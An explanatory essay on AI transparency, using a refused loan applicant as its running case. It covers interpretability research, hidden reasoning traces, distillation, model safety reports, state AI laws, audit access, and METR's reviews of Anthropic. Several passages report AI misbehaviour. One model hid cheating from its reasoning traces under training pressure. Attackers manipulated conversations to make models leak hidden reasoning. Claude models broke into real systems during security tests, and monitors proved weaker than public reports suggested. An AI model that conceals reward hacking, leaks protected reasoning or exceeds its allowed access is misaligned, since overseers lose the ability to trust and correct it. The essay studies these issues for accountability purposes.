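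Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the modified Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei also describes a circuit, a group of connected features, that Claude uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the answer changed as the explanation predicted.

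The public mostly sees successful cases like these. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Dallas circuit, acknowledges that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They also grouped related features by hand to make their diagrams readable. A reader who saw only the diagrams might think that Anthropic can trace most of what Claude does.

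| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can check if the weights are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | The company | Nothing |
| Extracting features | Its researchers, who choose the settings | The settings, if the researchers publish them |
| Labelling | Usually another AI model, with people checking the important cases | Sample passages, if the researchers publish them |
| Choosing what to publish | The researchers and their employer | The chosen cases, but not the discarded ones |

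None of this requires bad faith, because a team with millions of features has to leave almost all of them out of what it publishes, like the lender with too many reasons to fit in one letter. But if a company that supplies lenders found a feature that portrayed credit applicants unfavorably because of their names, no general rule would require it to publish the finding.

### How open models and tools widen the circle

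When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat these steps and make different choices. In 2024, Google published more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models so that researchers would not have to train their own. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for open models in 2025. Amodei wants more academics to join this research, since much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget.

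Outsiders who can run models themselves have already used that access to criticise the standard methods of explaining them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied one such method, sparse autoencoders, to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The automatically generated labels for the features they found scored about as well as those for trained models. A good label score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept in the label. Someone with only a company's published examples could not have run this test.

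But outside researchers can study only the models that companies choose to release openly. A finding about a small Gemma model may not hold for the Gemini model that a bank rents from Google. Outsiders can use the open tools to learn which methods to distrust, but they still have to rely on what the company says about the model they use.

### Who may read a model's reasoning

Reasoning traces look like a much easier way to learn why a model gave an answer, because the model writes them in ordinary language. The company can read them all, but its customers usually can't.

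OpenAI introduced this practice with o1-preview, announced in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It decided to hide the traces after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring them, according to the passage Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI argued that traces are useful for monitoring only if the model can write them freely, so it did not want to train the model to keep them polite or within policy. It also did not want customers to read the resulting traces. Willison, a software developer, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals from training on the traces, and was unhappy that he could no longer see how a prompt had worked.

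By 2026, hiding the reasoning trace had become normal for closed models. Google replaced the full traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in May 2025. In its developer guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI offers a summary to customers who request one, though some may first have to verify their organisation. Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning, which makes up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in the guide's example, or about 86%.

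Anthropic has become stricter about sharing its models' reasoning. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese edition of its documentation, *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking"), still told customers who needed full traces from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team, which might help in rare cases. By November, Anthropic's *Thinking* stated that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can ask for a summary, but current models leave it blank by default, and several may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer instead.

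Anthropic uses a different model to summarise Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary. Anthropic says the summaries keep the key ideas, but a bank can't test this because it doesn't have the original reasoning. Suppose a loan officer asks Claude to assess an application, and Claude's reasoning mentions the applicant's neighbourhood twice before it settles on income. A short, readable summary could mention only income, and neither the officer nor the applicant would know that the neighbourhood had come up.

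Readers can still check some summaries without the trace. Anthropic's example is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary gives the divisions, 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, and the answer, 21. Anyone can verify this arithmetic, whether or not the model reasoned that way. Readers can't check a summary of a loan assessment like this, because the reasons it gives can be true of the applicant without being the model's reasons.

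Full access would not settle that question either, because traces can omit what drove an answer. Dragan and Popa (2026) acknowledge this for Google's models in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a 2026 post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Vincent Cheng quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text. According to that passage, the share of cheating solutions whose traces did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning the cheating about as often as before.

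This result supports part of OpenAI's 2024 argument. If customers read every trace, a company would want to train the model to write presentable ones, and its own safety staff might then learn less from them. The result is not an argument against good summaries, though, because a separate model writes them, so a company can remove offensive material from the summary without putting any pressure on the reasoning itself.

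### The case for secrecy

The companies' main argument in 2026 is that others could copy their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, identifies reasoning traces as a prime target. It warns that a copy may have the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and so may help people who want to do harm.

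Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of such copying that the company attributes to MiniMax, a Chinese developer. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which began by early July 2026. Its operators manipulated conversations until the models repeated their hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

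Both companies then closed this route. Customers have to send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that someone who edited the earlier messages could trick Claude into decrypting and printing the reasoning. On the newest models, Anthropic's system therefore returns an error if the earlier messages have changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%.

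OpenAI made its fullest argument on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which the software developer Andrew O'Shei summarises in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). One type of attack for extracting reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries.

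That experiment is good evidence that exact traces are worth stealing. It also shows that the summaries left out something useful for the task. The text that is best for training a student model is not always best for a person, and a loan officer may be better off with a one-page summary than with fifty pages of false starts. Still, a company can't easily claim both that summaries reveal little and that customers lose nothing by getting only them.

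O'Shei objects that customers pay for the traces and need them to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. A trace isn't completely reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent gathering documents for a bank's loan files might begin to draw on sources it isn't allowed to use. A bank officer might notice this in the trace that day, but without the trace might not notice until the files were finished some weeks later.

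OpenAI has both commercial and safety motives for hiding its models' raw reasoning, so the policy is little evidence of which matters more. In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Its November 2026 post has headings on safety and national security, though the reasoning traces are surely no less valuable to a competitor now. OpenAI lets people read the raw reasoning of its open-weight models, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. It could hardly prevent this, since anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can see everything it writes.

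The danger of copying is a strong reason not to show raw traces to millions of anonymous accounts. It is a weaker reason to withhold a single trace from a bank the company knows, or from a regulator looking into one refusal, because copying a model requires many traces. But the technical protections apply in all these cases. The reasoning of Anthropic's models stays encrypted in the bank's own records, so an auditor given every file the bank has about a refusal still could not read the trace. Anthropic gives another good reason for the encryption, which is that traces can contain private information that a leaked transcript would otherwise expose.

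### What companies publish about a new model

Companies usually release a long report with a new model, under names such as model card, system card or safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers the risks that people will use the model to make weapons, break into computers or manipulate others, and the risk that Google will lose control of the model. For most of these risks, the report describes hypothetical threats, then tests against thresholds Google set, then testing by outsiders, and finally Google's conclusion.

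Some earlier reports were shorter or came later. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google had published its report on that model weeks after releasing it, and that an AI governance expert had called the report "meager". Customers were already using the model before Google described its risks.

A longer report gives critics more material. Google's own safety report includes figures on cheating that a model did not mention, which a company that wanted only to reassure readers would have left out. But the figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Google also chose to do the analysis and publish it, and if it had done neither, readers could not have known that anything was missing.

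People notice an omission more easily when a document has a stated scope. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for some of its highest-priority goals. In November 2026, Cheng pointed out that it contained no goal for alignment, the work of making models want what their developers intend. Readers could see this from the published document alone. The evidence behind a claim that a risk is low is harder to judge. When the research group METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, it relied partly on material that the public version left out.

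These reports also focus mostly on disasters and misuse, rather than on the questions a refused applicant would ask. A bank could read all of them without learning whether the model treats two equally qualified applicants alike.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The companies' reports are hard to compare because each company chooses its own topics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of a project led from Stanford University, scores every company on the same 100 questions. They cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it and what effects it has. A company gets one point for each question on which it has disclosed enough.

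Seven of the thirteen companies chose to write their own reports for the index, and the index team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The 2024 column shows the scores of companies that took part in the previous edition.

| Company | Model | Who prepared the report | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
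| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | – | 26 |
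| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | – | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. Four companies were new in 2025 and scored 22 on average, while five from the 2024 edition were gone. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49. The index team had also made the questions harder, which may explain part of this smaller decline. Meta and Mistral dropped by far more than the harder questions could easily explain, and IBM rose by 31 points despite them.

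DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta let people download their models in the table but disclosed less about them than Anthropic or Google did about theirs. The table therefore offers little evidence that companies that release weights are more open in general. Someone with the weights of DeepSeek-R1 can study its features and read all its reasoning traces without learning what data it was trained on.

The type of customer seems to affect how much a company discloses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports on its website that companies selling only to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. A bank can insist on answers before it buys a model, but a person using a free chatbot can't, nor can an applicant whose bank has already chosen a model. However, only four companies sold exclusively to businesses, and IBM's score of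 95 raises their average considerably.

The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum ended up near the middle. The index team suspects that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company happens to care about it. According to the theory of voluntary disclosure, customers should lose trust in a company that stays silent. But xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14, kept selling their products despite disclosing nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks.

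The index counts disclosures without testing whether they are accurate, and its team decides which ones earn points. All points carry equal weight, whether they are for describing the computing power used in training or for explaining how people can complain. The scores also describe models that the companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of each company's disclosure habits in 2025 than of what a customer can find out about its current model.

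### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

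The law leaves most of the content to the company.

| Subject | What a large developer must publish | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | How it sets thresholds and tests for them | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
| Safeguards | How it uses them to reduce the risk | Which safeguards are enough |
| Outside testers | How far it involved them | Whether to involve any |
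| Results | A summary | How much detail to give |
| Secrets | What kind of information it removed and why, as far as its secrecy allows | What to remove, at least at first |

In California, a company may cut information from what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to keep the full version for five years. This is much weaker than the European rule for credit scores, which leaves the decision to an authority or court, because the company itself decides what to cut and the state would have to review that decision later.

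In the 2025 essay, Amodei had asked for much the same kind of law. Amodei thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, but that they could disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. SB 53, however, does not single out interpretability, and a developer can comply without showing anybody a feature or a reasoning trace.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The governor signed it that December only with an agreement on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. As in California, large developers must publish a safety framework in their own words. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that these developers could already register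 with the state. They will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to a million dollars. Neither state requires them to hire an auditor, but Illinois will from 2028.

Both laws are about catastrophes. California defines one as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, for example through a weapon or a cyberattack. If a model led banks to refuse thousands of applicants unfairly, that would not qualify, so the developer would not have to mention it in the report.

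California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to a million dollars. This limits how safe a company can claim its model is, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and would first need to find out that the statement was false. The evidence would be in the company's test results, its model's reasoning traces and what its staff remember. The law gives some protection to employees who report a serious danger.

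## Checks by people the explainer does not control

An attorney general who suspects that a developer has lied about its model's risks and a regulator who doubts what a bank says in its refusal letters both need evidence from inside the company. To get it, they need an examiner who can look firsthand, and what the examiner finds depends largely on how much access the provider or the law allows.

### Three levels of access

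An examiner with query access, also called black-box access, can send the system their own inputs and record the outputs. An examiner with internal, or white-box, access can also study the model's weights and activity, and retrain it. Examiners may also have access to the code, the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this outside-the-box access.

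| What the examiner sees | What they can establish about a credit model | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Whether a change to an application changes the decision, and how often the model refuses different groups in a test | Whether it has rare faults that no test triggers, and what causes a fault |
| The model's internals | What the model registers about an applicant, and which part of it produces a fault | Which data or design choice led to the fault |
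| Code, training data and documents | Where a fault came from, and whether the company knew about it | How the finished model behaves, unless they can also run it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because the system's answers show how it behaves in use. A bank's documents alone might not show this, because they could describe a model the bank no longer runs.

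But an examiner can only ever try a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of applicants, the chance that *n* random test cases all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A test with 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one applicant in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

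Internal access helps an examiner know where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries only let the auditor collect examples, but with internal access they can also train a classifier to predict from the model's activity whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics. An examiner could run the same test for ethnicity on a model that processes loan applications, though information about an applicant may be present in the model's activity without affecting the decision.

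Training data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that earlier users of widely used datasets had overlooked. Company documents can also show whether managers released a model they knew had a fault.

When Casper and colleagues argued for giving outside auditors more access, audits of the leading models had mostly relied on queries and brief documents such as model cards. A later Anthropic exercise, run in 2025 with a deliberately flawed model, supports their argument. The only team that failed to find the flaw was the one limited to queries.

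Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then have the company run them on the real one. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Secrecy therefore seems a better reason for controlling how auditors work than for keeping them out. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

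### Testing decisions instead of explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a system should ignore the provider's explanations. Suppose the bank tells a regulator that it refuses applicants because of their income, not their sex. To check this, the regulator has to enter pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The regulator then knows whether sex affects the decisions and no longer needs the bank's statement. These tests may resemble an explanation method, but the regulator designs them and has no reason to hide discrimination.

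The regulator still has to decide what to test. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a loan, all earning 35,000. Those with three years in the job score 65 and get the loan, and those with one year score 45 and don't.

| | Three years in the job | One year in the job | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Women | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Changing the sex on an application never changes the result, because the formula doesn't use it. Yet the bank approves 60% of the men and only 40% of the women, so it fails a test of demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Bordt and colleagues also mention equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, but the bank doesn't know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Whether the bank passes thus depends on the test, as an explanation depends on the method. But the regulator now chooses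 the test, and gains nothing from a result that makes the bank look fair.

An examiner with full access to the code and data could see whether the bank had tampered with its explanation method, but couldn't determine which of several reasonable explanations was correct, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend direct testing in this case too. They acknowledge that researchers still need to work out which legal questions an examiner can answer with queries alone.

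### What a single applicant needs

The refused applicant whose record lists one year in the job instead of three would gain little from such an audit, because the bank's formula works as intended and the mistake is in the data. A regulator could test the formula on a million invented applications without finding that mistake. The applicant knows the correct number of years but needs to learn that it affected the decision.

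Applicants can't run the tests themselves either. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that checking whether a provider's explanations are consistent takes many pairs of decisions and explanations, which a single customer can't collect. Bordt and colleagues mention that people could pool their pairs. That might reveal a pattern of discrimination, but it probably wouldn't reveal an isolated wrong entry.

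The argument for ignoring explanations is therefore convincing for a regulator but much weaker for an applicant. But the applicant's explanation doesn't have to come from the bank. An ombudsman with query access could enter the applicant's record, change parts of it, and report, for example, that either 20,000 more in income or two more years in the job would have been enough for approval. Like the bank, the ombudsman would have to choose what to report, but would have no stake in the answer. Doing this for every refusal would be too expensive, but it could work for people who complain.

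### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. If the bank publishes its formula, the applicant can work out 30 + 10 × 1 = 40 and see that the bank has counted only one year. The bank no longer chooses an explanation method, a reference dataset or a distance measure.

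Bordt and colleagues write that if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to the owner of an opaque model, the only solution is to forbid such models and fall back on readable ones. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial context. They also warn that a ban might impede innovation.

The bank would still choose the inputs and weights, and it could pick whichever of several equally accurate formulas is easiest to defend. If the bank keeps its formula secret, a readable model doesn't help the applicant, who still has only the letter. And some systems have no simple substitute, since a short formula can't replace a language model that reads applicants' letters and bank statements.

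### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

For a bank that wants to keep its model both opaque and secret, cryptographers have another remedy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav and colleagues use such proofs in their system, ExpProof, which works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later swap in different weights that match it.
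2. The bank also commits to a secret random number and, unless they are public, to the settings of its explanation method.
3. The applicant submits their data along with a random number of their own.
4. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation from the committed model with the stated method.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The method is LIME, which creates random variations of the applicant's record and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. The two random numbers together determine the variations, so the bank can't keep drawing new ones until it likes the result. LIME looks for the weights *w* that

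minimise Σ π_i × (f(z_i) − w · z_i)² + |w|.

- z_i is one variation of the record, and the sum Σ covers all of them.
- f(z_i) is the model's output for that variation.
- π_i is larger the closer z_i is to the real record.
- w contains one weight for each input, and w · z_i is the simple formula's prediction.
- |w| is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which favours explanations that use few inputs.

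The inputs with the largest weights become the stated reasons. The bank proves only that its weights are very close to the best possible ones, which takes less computing than repeating the whole search inside the proof.

In tests on three standard datasets, including German Credit, the bank's part took at most about a minute and a half, and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds. But the models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests.

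A variant of the method, which first finds a nearby record with the opposite outcome and explains the decision there, took almost five minutes. The variant helps people far from the threshold, because every small change to their record still leads to a refusal and LIME has no differences in outcome to analyze.

A valid proof stops the bank from using one model for decisions and a more innocuous one for explanations, or from changing its model after an audit. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank could train a model from the start to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require a separate proof about the training. ExpProof also doesn't check the applicant's data, so someone refused because of a wrong entry would still receive a valid proof.

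The bank also still chooses the explanation method and its settings, which can determine whether income or years in the job comes out as the main reason. Either explanation could come with a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the bank followed its stated procedure. If a regulator set the method and settings for all lenders, applicants could use the proof to check their bank's compliance without waiting for an inspection.

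Proofs for large language models are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A customer could then tell if a service had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so a minute of computing would become more than an hour. The proof also doesn't explain the response, so a bank could prove which model had processed an application but still not know why the model recommended refusing it.

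### What METR saw at Anthropic

The public mostly relies on examiners to whom the companies give access to learn more about the most capable models. The research group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different access each time. For a 2025 review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of it, and interviewed key employees. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

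Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not test the models or the company's safeguards.

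Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because published details of weak spots in its monitoring could end up in the training data of later models. Still, people who read only the public report would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and could learn this only from someone who had seen the internal version.

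Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case. But if a company vetoes a review, the public may never hear of it, so published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto.

The terms changed in October 2026. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that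 METR had found most informative from that report, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR saw far more than it had for the previous review, but readers could check less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

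METR has not always endorsed what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

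An outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of relevant transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

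### Who selects, pays and admits the examiner

METR's critics doubt that it is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

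The funding link is indirect, and Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. METR's critical reviews also count against the idea that it says whatever Anthropic wants. The stronger objection is that Anthropic chose METR and can withdraw its access. Even a scrupulous examiner may hesitate to publish a finding if it could lose access as a result. Amodei has compared examiners like METR to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that a company can't opt out of oversight that the law requires.

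An examiner paid by the company under review can still be useful. Companies generally pay their own financial auditors, but US law limits what both sides can do. Casper and colleagues describe common standards for auditors, legal rules against conflicts of interest, and government agencies that enforce them. AI audits had no widely accepted norms when they wrote in 2024. In the Austrian credit-scoring case, the court chose the expert who decided what the customer would need to see, so the scoring firm could not pick a more lenient one.

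An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so they will no longer be free to decide whether an outsider examines them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first in any US state to require such audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on who selects the auditors, what the auditors may see, and how much of their findings the public can read. The law resembles those of California and New York, which are about catastrophes, so it is unlikely to help someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.
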